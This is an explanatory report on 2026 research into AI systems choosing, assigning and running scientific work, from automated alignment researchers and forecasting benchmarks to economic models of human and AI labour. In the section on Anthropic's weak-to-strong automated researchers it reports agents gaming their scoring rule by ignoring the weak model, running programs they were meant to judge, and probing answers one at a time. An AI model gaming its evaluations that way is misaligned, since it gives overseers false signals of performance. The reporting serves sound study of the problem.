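Testing an idea in AI research no longer always takes 100 hours of a person's time. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in one of two test settings, an automated system successfully ran more than 90% of the ideas from two Claude models. If agents can test ideas with little human time, being able to predict the best one matters less.

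In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small language models. Sycophancy is agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes and received a score, then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

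The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. It then ran the agents 30 times with one of these ideas as the starting point and 30 times without. Agents that received a human idea had to try it first, but could then improve or abandon it. Both sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving five agents working together five different human ideas didn't help either.

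Chen and colleagues point out that all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the experiment only tested whether a person needed to set the starting direction. It does not show that human ideas are worthless. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. Agents can also recover from a poor start if they search for a long time and get a score after every attempt. People had already done the hardest part of posing the question when they chose the faults and built the tests that measured them.

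The same caution applies to the direct contest between agents and people. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. In its shorter account, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

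The difference in price may matter more than the result of this contest, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers earned $150. A laboratory with a fast, trustworthy score should probably let agents search for methods and have its people work on what the score should measure.

### Predicting results when experiments are expensive

Few laboratories can try 150 methods in two days. A biologist who can afford only three animal studies has to predict which ones will be worth running. Several research teams have tested whether AI could make such predictions better.

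In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could pick which of two competing methods from AI papers had performed better on standard tests. Models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1, after being trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and allowed to search older papers, chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new cases. On a harder set of 45 pairs, it was right about 29, while majority votes among five experts were right about 22, no better than guessing. A gap of seven pairs is small, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. But the trained model also reached 64% on unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, and it could not have read those results beforehand.

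In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models that had no special training. They had AI propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict each new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, the idea a forecaster ranks highest delivers on average √R² of the gain from the best idea available, which for Claude Opus 5.5 is √0.49, or 70%.

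A laboratory that can run only one in ten of its proposed experiments would find such a forecaster useful. But the study did not compare it with human forecasters, and the tasks came from old public competitions whose solutions may have been in the models' training data. Half the proposals were also deliberate attempts to lower the score, so choosing among ideas that are all meant to help may be harder.

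Results in the natural sciences are even harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%.

The more important difference was that the experts could better judge which of their predictions were likely to be right. Both experts and models rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. An expert could therefore skip some experiments fairly safely and spend the money on others, but the models' ratings didn't help identify which experiments to skip. The models in this test, such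 as GPT-5.2, are no longer the best, so a laboratory should check whether a current model's confidence matches its accuracy before assuming that people still have this advantage.

### TASTE and the problem of using experts as the standard

Some research proposals can't be scored against results for years, if ever. Proposals to study the risks of future AI systems are an example, because those systems don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tests whether models agree with experienced researchers about which AI safety proposals are better.

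Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Each prompt was a question that might motivate a research project. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each prompt, four of the ten scored the proposals alone, then again after discussing them in pairs.

At first the researchers barely agreed. When one researcher preferred a proposal to another, a colleague shared the preference only 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that met three conditions:

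- After discussion, one researcher reported strong confidence in the scores for both proposals.
- That researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points.
- Neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs. Without this limit, a single proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166.

This left 92 pairs, and the confident researcher's preference counted as the right answer. To estimate how well people do, the team checked these answers against scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The scores matched the answers 77% of the time overall, and 83% of the time in the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

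The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The models did poorly partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered its prompt, which the instructions told them not to do. This mattered less on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, where Fable 5 reached 69%.

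The 77% measures how often experts agreed, not how accurate they were. It covers only pairs of proposals where one expert was sure and saw a wide gap in quality, and it would be much lower for an ordinary set of proposals. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so all ten researchers could share a mistake. The experience of Si and colleagues, whose experts rated ideas before anyone had tried them, makes that a real possibility. A model scored against the researchers' judgements would lose marks for disagreeing with them, even if its judgement was better than theirs, and gain marks for copying their prejudices.

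Baig and colleagues found that 17% of disagreements in the recorded discussions arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 23% because the researchers disagreed about the likely results, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. How much weight importance deserves is partly a value judgement, so in some of these cases neither researcher was wrong. Even a model that predicts results perfectly can fail such a test because it has different priorities.

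TASTE shows that most models can't yet stand in for an experienced colleague's opinion, even in fairly clear cases. Only the results of the research can show whether that opinion picks out better projects.

### Choosing the next step in a project

Scientists also need judgement during a project, for example to decide whether a puzzling result deserves another day of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of these smaller decisions. The company searched its researchers' recorded sessions with Claude and found 129 moments when someone took a detour they later had to abandon. It showed various models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

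Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. All 129 moments in the comparison were ones where a researcher is known to have chosen poorly, so these figures don't show that the model has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If strong moves and detours were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong moves would win 42% overall. Nobody knows the true mix, and many decisions are neither detours nor strong moves.

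The judging is also a problem. The judge had evidence that the researcher's path had led nowhere, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have failed too. This hindsight favours the model when the researcher took a detour and the researcher when they made a strong move, so it could exaggerate both results. A Claude judge might also favour suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result shows that it didn't always favour them, but doesn't rule out a milder bias.

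The improvement between models is more informative than either score because both were tested on the same 129 moments. The later model offered a better step in about 17 more of them. A tool that offers a better step in over half of a researcher's bad moments would be valuable if researchers recognized those moments as they happened. They usually don't, so a laboratory could ask a model for a second opinion at fixed times, such as before every run that will take more than a day, and record whether following the advice helps.

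### What a group of scientists adds

All these tests compare a model with individuals or a few people voting. In science, many people usually work on a problem, and their mistakes can cancel out. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared groups as well as individuals, using 25 models, 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students.

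The team used machine learning to find which features of an academic paper best predict whether it discusses racial or gender inequality. One such feature is the estimated share of women among the authors. Before seeing the results, the people and models guessed which features were most important and gave a theory to explain their guesses. They also guessed which of 78 possible pairs of features mattered in combination. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the machine-learning results, and 0 meant no better than chance.

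| Task | Average person | Average model | All people pooled | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, racial inequality | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Single features, gender inequality | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Pairs of features, racial inequality | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Pairs of features, gender inequality | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The average model matched or beat the average person on every task, with a large lead on pairs of features for racial inequality. Pooling the predictions put people ahead on single features, although their lead for gender inequality could be due to chance. Groups of people also beat equally large groups of models on single features, so having more people than models didn't explain the result. People's predictions were 86% more varied on average, so more of their errors cancelled out.

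People's theories also varied more. When the team grouped the written explanations by meaning, at least 92% of the models' explanations fell into a dense cluster in every condition, compared with 10% to 32% of people's. A field that explores only one cluster will miss whatever lies outside it, though a different theory isn't necessarily a good one. Variety didn't protect people from every shared blind spot. Only 18 of the 98 participants, human and AI combined, correctly picked the share of women authors as a predictor of papers about racial inequality.

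The models' theories were also more complicated. They typically had about seven causal links and five unmeasured variables, compared with five and two in people's theories, and their explanations were more than twice as long. Reviewers who didn't know the source preferred the models' theories, but more complicated theories didn't come with more accurate predictions. People who choose between proposals by reading them will probably favour the elaborate ones, whoever wrote them.

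After seeing the results, models rewrote their theories more than people did, but models that had been badly wrong changed theirs no more than models that had been nearly right. People changed their theories more when their predictions had been worse, which is useful in a project that depends on learning from failure. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were poor at learning from failure.

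Li and colleagues call their work a single case study. They supplied the variables and required answers in a fixed format, which may have suited the models, and nobody had to invent a question. They suggest testing teams of several people and one strong model, because they expect a second model to add little variety. Such a team would take a lot of people's time, since the people in this study typically spent more than two hours on the tasks, so a laboratory might use one only for decisions that commit a year's work.

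### How a laboratory can test its judgement against a model's

Published averages can't tell a laboratory whether its own people choose better than the model it uses. It can find out by having both make forecasts and then carrying out some of the projects. Suppose it has 60 proposals and can afford to spend part of its budget on the test:

1. Someone who won't take part in the forecasting removes the names of the proposers and rewrites every proposal in the same format and at the same length. This keeps polish and ambition from standing in for quality.
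2. The laboratory decides what will count as success for each proposal, and by when. "The effect appears in a second batch of cells by June" will do, but "an interesting result" won't. It discusses separately whether a success would be worth having, because that is a judgement of value.
3. Each scientist and the model independently give every proposal a probability of success. In TASTE, some models changed their answers by up to 25 percentage points when two proposals swapped places, so the laboratory should ask the model several times with the proposals in different orders. The scientists can then discuss their forecasts and revise them, but the laboratory keeps both versions.
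4. A random draw picks, say, 12 proposals to carry out, whatever their rank. The people or agents who do the work don't see the forecasts.
5. Reviewers who don't know the forecasts either decide whether each project met its definition of success.

The random draw is the step a laboratory will most want to skip, because it means spending money on projects that nobody favours. But a laboratory that runs only its favourites never learns which good ideas it turned down. It can limit the cost by choosing most projects as usual and reserving perhaps one in five for the draw, as long as it compares the forecasters only on the randomly chosen projects.

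A simple way to compare them is the Brier score. For each project, count the outcome as 1 for success and 0 for failure, subtract it from the forecast and square the difference. The forecaster's score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is an example with invented figures and only four projects, to keep the arithmetic short:

| Project | Outcome | Team's forecast | Model's forecast | Average of the two |
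|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| B | Failure | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| C | Failure | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| D | Success | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.125** | **0.165** | **0.111** |

Suppose a laboratory's team forecasts the success of proposed projects more accurately than an AI model, but the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either because they make their worst mistakes on different projects. The laboratory should then use both. If the model alone did best, and adding the team's forecasts made its own less accurate, accuracy would no longer be a reason to have people rank proposals. The laboratory would still need people to define success and decide what it is worth.

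Twelve projects will rarely be enough to show whether the team or the model is the better judge. Suppose that in ten pairs of projects, the two disagree about which project will do better. Even if they were equally good judges, one of them would be right in at least eight of the ten pairs about 11% of the time. The laboratory should therefore combine results from several rounds. This might take a month for a group that trains small AI models, but years for one that works with mice.

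Slower laboratories can start with projects they finished but never published, including the failures. They give the original proposals to the model and to scientists who don't know how the work turned out. This takes few resources, but it covers only ideas that somebody thought worth trying, so it can't show which ideas the laboratory was wrong to reject. Whichever version of the test it uses, the laboratory should repeat it when it changes models, since earlier results may no longer hold.

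## Assigning questions to people or to AI

A laboratory with a list of promising questions has to decide who works on each. It can't always give a question to whoever would answer it best, because a senior scientist may be the best choice for fifty questions and have time for only two. Economists therefore look for the questions where that scientist would most improve on the next best worker. AI changes this comparison because the next best worker may now be an AI system.

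### Distance from what is known

*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) models research questions as points on a line, with similar questions close together. Each question's answer is a number, and the answers wander up and down at random along the line (Brownian motion). Knowing one answer therefore allows a good guess at nearby answers but a poor guess at distant ones. Protein structures follow roughly this pattern. Proteins with similar amino acid sequences usually fold into similar shapes, so a measured structure helps biologists predict the structures of related proteins.

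The uncertainty about a question is the variance of the best guess, meaning its expected squared error. For a question at distance d beyond the outermost known answer, the variance is d. For a question between two known answers that are X apart, at distance d from one of them, the variance is d(X − d)/X, which is smaller because known answers on both sides inform the guess.

People use these guesses to decide whether to act. Acting on a guess is worth 1 − (squared error)/q, where q represents how much error people can tolerate, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting is therefore worth 1 − variance/q on average, so people should act only when the variance is below q.

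The best question beyond the frontier is 3q away, and its answer is worth 1.5q. An answer only q away is worth 0.83q, since it covers few new questions. An extremely distant answer is worth q, because it improves guesses only about nearby questions and leaves a gap where nobody knows enough to act. Carnehl and Schneider show that such a distant answer can still become worthwhile later, when other researchers fill the gap, provided that research costs are moderate and the funder is patient.

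### Sending scarce geniuses where they matter most

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, use this framework to divide work between people and AI. Questions arrive at random between 0 and 1, the only known answer is at 0.5, and a manager assigns each question to one of three kinds of worker. The value of an answer depends on d, the question's distance from 0.5:

- A routine worker guesses from existing knowledge. The answer is worth 1 − d/q up to a distance of q, and nothing beyond it.
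- A human genius can work out the exact answer at any distance, but the effort costs ηd², which leaves 1 − ηd².
- An AI genius does the same at a cost of η_AI d², which leaves 1 − η_AI d².

The Greek letter η (eta) measures inefficiency, so a higher value is worse. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that η_AI is at least as high as η, which means AI never beats the best people. Suppose q = 0.3, η = 1 and η_AI = 2, and there are enough human geniuses for a tenth of the questions.

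| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius | Human lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Without AI, the manager compares human geniuses with routine workers. The geniuses' lead over routine workers is d/q − ηd² as long as routine workers can still answer. It peaks at a distance of 0.3, where routine workers give up, and then shrinks because the geniuses' costs keep rising. So the geniuses take the questions at distances between about 0.29 and 0.34, routine workers take all closer questions, and the most distant 32% go unanswered. The total value is about 0.39, on a scale where 1 means a perfect answer to every question at no cost.

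Once AI geniuses are available without limit, the manager has to compare them with the human ones:

(1 − ηd²) − (1 − η_AI d²) = (η_AI − η)d²

People's lead over AI grows with the square of the distance, so people should take the most distant questions. Here those are the tenth of questions at a distance of 0.45 or more. AI working alone would produce a total of 0.833, since d² averages 1/12 across the questions and 1 − 2/12 = 0.833. People's lead averages 0.226 on their tenth, so they add about 0.023 to the total. If AI improves to η_AI = 1.1, they add only about 0.002.

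Moving to the frontier can leave a scientist worse off, because the work becomes more novel but the scientist becomes easier to replace. Without AI, a human genius who found time for one more question would add 0.88. With AI, the figure falls to 0.20, and with the improved AI it falls to 0.02.

Routine workers fare worse. AI matches or outperforms them when 1 − η_AI d² ≥ 1 − d/q, which simplifies to η_AI ≤ 1/(qd). This condition is hardest to meet at the edge of their range, where d = q, so AI displaces them completely when η_AI ≤ 1/q². With q = 0.3 the threshold is 11.1, so even an AI five times as inefficient as the one in the example would displace every routine worker. If η_AI were 16, routine workers would keep only the questions with d between 0.21 and 0.3, where their answers are worth least.

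Real organisations take time to reassign people. In what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call the short run, routine workers keep their old questions and AI takes only the rest. The total in the example is then 0.61, compared with 0.86 once the manager reassigns the routine work too. This shortfall is about eleven times as large as what the human geniuses add, although the calculation leaves out what happens to the routine workers.

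### What the model takes for granted

The manager's job is easier in this model than in a real laboratory. Questions arrive from outside, all equally important, and the manager can see how far each one lies from existing knowledge. Real researchers have to find their own questions, and one that looks routine may take years to answer. The experts who rated AI's research ideas for Si and colleagues were poor at telling which would work, so a manager may be just as bad at judging how far a question lies from existing knowledge.

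Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also assume that nobody reuses a genius's answer, which leaves out much of the value of frontier research. On their own, the routine workers in the example produce a total of 0.30. If somebody published exact answers to the two most distant questions, at 0 and 1, the variance would nowhere exceed 0.125, and the routine workers' total would rise to 0.72. But AI geniuses could also supply those two answers, so this is a reason to publish frontier work, not to have people do it.

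The most important assumption is that AI never beats the best people, because the sign of η_AI − η determines who should work at the frontier. This assumption held up well in one test from early 2026. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated economics papers with human ones and finds that only 7 of 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both idea and execution. People were better at both, but idea quality accounted for about 71% of the gap and execution for 29%, so a division of labour by comparative advantage would assign people to ideas.

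In other fields the assumption looks weaker. AI models did better than most of the individual social scientists on most of the tasks that Li and colleagues set, though this doesn't show how the models compare with the best social scientists. In mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis was about as far from existing knowledge as a question can be. Pagel reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude, after people had failed to prove it for more than 160 years. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's lead over AI is greatest on the questions furthest from existing knowledge.

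### When AI is better but computing capacity is scarce

Suppose that AI improves to η_AI = 0.5 while people stay at η = 1. AI now leads by 0.5d², and its lead is greatest at the frontier. If AI were still unlimited, it would do everything. If computing capacity is scarce, the manager saves AI for the distant questions and gives people closer ones:

| Share of questions AI has capacity for | Distance of the questions human geniuses take | What they add to the total |
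|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.070 |
| 90% | 0 to 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 100% | None | 0 |

In the first row, people who are worse than AI at every distance add three times as much as the people in the original example, who were better than AI at every distance. They add more because they replace routine workers, whose guesses at that distance are poor. The people in the original example added less because an AI with time to spare could have answered the same questions.

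A laboratory needs to find out whether its people's lead over AI grows or shrinks as questions become more novel. It could have both attempt the same sample of familiar and unfamiliar questions, and have reviewers grade the answers without knowing who produced them. If the lead shrinks with novelty, the laboratory would do better to give its best people the familiar questions and leave the unfamiliar ones to AI.

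The human role in the first two rows rests entirely on comparative advantage. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives the optimistic version of that argument. In its example, one unit of computing capacity can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour's appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. Using AI for the appointment would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so the human doctor keeps the job. The argument still holds as more data centres are built, because a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do.

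According to Noahpinion, plentiful, well-paid work for people is possible but not guaranteed. It depends on a limit that constrains AI but not people. A shortage of chips is such a limit, but a shortage of energy is not, because data centres could bid up the price of energy that people need to live. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed once cars could make better use of the land and human effort that horses required.

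Even when chips are scarce, comparative advantage protects the doctor's job better than their pay. AI needs a fifth of a unit of capacity to produce $200 of medicine. As long as that capacity can earn $400 in engineering, nobody will use it to replace the doctor. If capacity grows until another unit adds only $50 of value anywhere, a fifth of a unit costs $10, and no clinic has to pay the doctor more than $10 for the same work.

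*Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu, 2026) derives the general rule that, in a competitive market, the hourly wage for work agents can do equally well is at most λ × k × r. Here r is the hourly rent of a chip, k is the number of chip-hours an agent needs for an hour of work, and λ is the number of agent-hours that match one hour of a person's time. At 2024 and 2025 prices, Zhu's illustrative ceilings run from 5 cents to $10 an hour.

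In Anthropic's experiment on training away faults in models, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. On work that both could do, an hour of the researcher's time would have to be worth about 38 agent-hours to justify the price. This comparison doesn't cover work that agents can't do, so a lab head can also ask whether a researcher's salary pays for any of that work.

### Bottleneck work when computers can do everything

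*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains why comparative advantage wouldn't reserve any essential part of research for people. The paper assumes that computing capacity keeps growing and that we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do all valuable work at some finite cost. Some work is a bottleneck, because the economy can't keep growing unless that work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and advancing science. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary, because the economy can grow without more of it.

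Suppose every research project needs one experimental design and one data analysis, and people make all the designs while AI does all the analyses. As computing capacity grows and the number of people doesn't, AI could soon do a thousand analyses for every design. The extra capacity would be useless unless AI used some of it to make designs. AI therefore ends up doing both, even though people keep their comparative advantage in designs. People can still make designs, but projects don't have to wait for them to do so.

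Their pay then depends on how much computing capacity they save. If it takes 100 units of capacity to replace a designer, the designer earns the price of 100 units. This pay stays roughly fixed while the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo argues that workers' combined wages can't fall below their old level, because workers could always cut themselves off from AI and produce what they did before. This no longer holds if AI competes with them for other scarce resources, such as land.

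In Restrepo's extension of the analysis to science, scientists' work simply adds to what computers do, and growth in computing capacity sets the pace of discovery. The effect on scientists depends on what limits automation. If computing capacity is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and people have time to move to others. If nobody knows how to automate a task, the last people who can do it may earn a large premium. That premium disappears when someone finds a method, so a high salary for a rare research skill could be temporary.

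All of this assumes that enough computing can replace any human work. Restrepo applies this assumption even to therapy, where a sufficiently good AI might make up for the missing human touch. The assumption is plausible for analyses and designs, but it doesn't fit decisions that need human authority, such as the choice of public research priorities, and these could remain a human bottleneck.

### When good questions become scarce

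Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, responds to *Genius on Demand* by asking what would be scarce once AI is plentiful. Research questions themselves might be. Garicano builds on *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), in which Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model organisations where workers pass the problems they can't solve to someone who knows more. When AI agents replace the workers, the most knowledgeable people help the agents with the hard cases.

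How people fare depends on whether there is more computing capacity than AI needs to attempt every problem that is ready for it. It also depends on whether AI can work alone or needs a person to judge, take responsibility or do something physical.

| Situation | Who earns the income | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| More problems than computing capacity | People and the owners of computing capacity | Everyone has work. Those who know less than AI work with its help, and those who know more solve what it can't. |
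| More capacity than problems, and AI works alone | Mainly the owners of the problems | Those who know less than AI lose their jobs. |
| More capacity than problems, but each problem needs a person | People | Everyone has work, and pay becomes more equal. |

Garicano gives radiology as an example of a job that still needs a person, because scans vary in practice and someone has to be liable for mistakes. As a result, demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs by 2025, even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them and AI beat them on some benchmarks in 2017. Heidari and Mohseni want research institutions to insist on an accountable person for every project, which would push science towards the third row.

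In the second row, the owner of a problem might be a hospital that holds patient records or an observatory that controls a telescope. But people can also create new problems for AI to solve. Doing so has what Garicano calls a packaging cost, which covers specifying the task, supplying the data and checking the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 80% of the problems it attempts. If packaging costs 0.3, each new problem yields an expected surplus of 0.5, so people keep creating them until computing capacity is scarce again and human time is worth something. If packaging costs 0.9, nobody creates new problems, and there are soon none left for AI to solve.

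A funder can lower the cost of packaging problems, which means turning vague aims into precise questions, by paying for shared datasets, precise definitions and reliable tests. Garicano thinks science has a vast stock of hard problems left, so a shortage seems unlikely, but most of them are not yet in a form that an agent could attempt. The argument doesn't require people to do the packaging. If AI did it cheaply, computing capacity would stay scarce and people would keep some paid work, but that work would no longer include packaging.

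In laboratory sciences, equipment may run short before questions or computing capacity do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing it stays high. The manager then has to decide which questions deserve time at the bench, whether a person or an AI proposed them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose a market in which AI agents and human researchers trade for scarce laboratory resources, so that prices would largely determine which questions get tested. They acknowledge that economic value can't capture every outcome that matters. A market would also favour questions with rich backers, unless a public funder gave the other bidders money.

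### Assigning questions to teams

*Genius on Demand* assigns each question to one worker, but most research takes several skills. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model a firm that needs both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Because a weak skill holds back the whole job, they measure competence with the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is 1.8 for either person alone. The pair averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 on both skills would beat either person but lose to the pair. Running more copies of the AI wouldn't help, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

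A laboratory that tests AI against its scientists one at a time may replace a team that was better than the AI. The same tests would also undervalue anyone whose main skill is helping others work together. In the example by Imas and colleagues, a coordinator scores only 1 at both coding and writing, but earns 2.41 in a team and would earn 0.70 alone. The coordinator earns more in a team because they make everyone around them more productive.

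AI agents have so far coordinated badly. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which groups of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they misunderstood one another or lost information when handing over work. Newer systems may do better. Human teams eventually become less productive per person as they grow, because coordination takes up more of their time. In the model, if AI agents coordinated well enough to escape that limit, a large group of them could suddenly overtake human teams, after a long period in which AI had only changed who did what within those teams.

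Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a tool and ask which scientists can use it. In their model, all scientists know their field, but only AI experts know how to apply AI to it. As AI becomes useful for more tasks, the AI experts take over those tasks and their pay rises relative to everyone else's. Their *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (2026), which sets out the underlying model, shows that having more AI experts increases the gain in output and reduces the inequality. A department where everyone relies on one AI specialist would therefore gain less from better AI than one where many scientists have learned to use it.

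Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that AI will have difficulty matching human judgement in some research tasks for roughly the next ten years, but they don't rule out that it will catch up eventually. Their model can help a laboratory divide work among its scientists, but it can't show that the laboratory will continue to need them.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also warn that some tasks may have too few people. Suppose a laboratory has 16 scientists working across four stages, and its output is proportional to the geometric mean of the number of staff at each stage. With four people at every stage, the mean is 4. If better AI tools draw people to the first two stages and the numbers become 7, 7, 1 and 1, the mean falls to 2.6, and output drops by about a third. They see this risk in materials science, where AI speeds up the design of new compounds but people still have to make them. When AI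 frees a chemist from design work, the laboratory should check where samples are waiting before giving the chemist another question.

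## Running experiments and gathering data

Experiments that run entirely on computers need people least. Standard laboratory work needs them more, and research on animals, patients, field sites or communities needs them most, partly because somebody has to ask for permission and be trusted with it.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a test of how much agents can do when the whole experiment runs on computers. The test used a problem from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers study a small-scale version in which a weak model trains a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured how much each training method closed the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those scores are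 60% and 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a task that involved judging which of two chatbot replies was better. Their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, training models, analysing the results and sharing what they found. The agents recovered 97% of the gap after 800 cumulative hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

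The comparison is biased towards the agents. The two researchers only refined existing methods, and at eight hours a day they would have worked about 110 hours between them. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tailor their methods to the test. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks and 47% on coding tasks that they hadn't seen. The coding figure was still double the human result.

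People chose the problem because it had a single objective measure of success, which made it "unusually well-suited to automation". The experiment therefore shows that agents can take over the search once somebody has found such a problem, but it is weak evidence about problems without such a measure.

People also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Starting from human ideas made no difference in the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used a different problem and supplied specific ideas rather than vague directions. Variety may have helped Anthropic's nine agents more than human insight did. But when Wen and colleagues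 had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas clustered around a few approaches and led to much worse results. Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow also did worse than agents that planned their own work.

The researchers wrote the scoring rule too, and some agents gamed it. On the mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model it was supposed to learn from. On the coding tasks, agents were supposed to predict whether a program was correct, but they ran the programs instead. Others found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

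People therefore can't finish writing a score before the agents start, because somebody has to keep reading the methods that score best. The reason to use a person here is performance, so it would no longer apply if another AI system caught such tricks at least as reliably. The job seems manageable for now, as Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent devising their own.

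The researchers' last contribution was to test whether a result held where it mattered, by trying one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training systems. The method improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the method behind the 97% may still be untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect the result was weak because they applied the method in a simple way. The trial shows why someone must decide where a result needs to hold and fund a test there, though one failure doesn't mean that agents' discoveries never carry over.

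In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic later wrote that setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". That is a fair description of the experiments, all of which the agents designed, but it undervalues the human work of building tests that were hard to cheat on and catching the agents that cheated anyway. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main constraint on this kind of research.

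### Who did what in a robotic laboratory

Biology experiments also require physical work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. Over six rounds and six months, the robots tested 29,527 different mixtures. The cheapest produced a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

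| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal and choosing the test protein | People |
| Writing software checks to reject unworkable designs | People |
| Designing the mixtures | GPT-5 |
| Writing the robots' instructions | People |
| Preparing ingredients and loading the machines | People |
| Dispensing, incubating and measuring | Robots |
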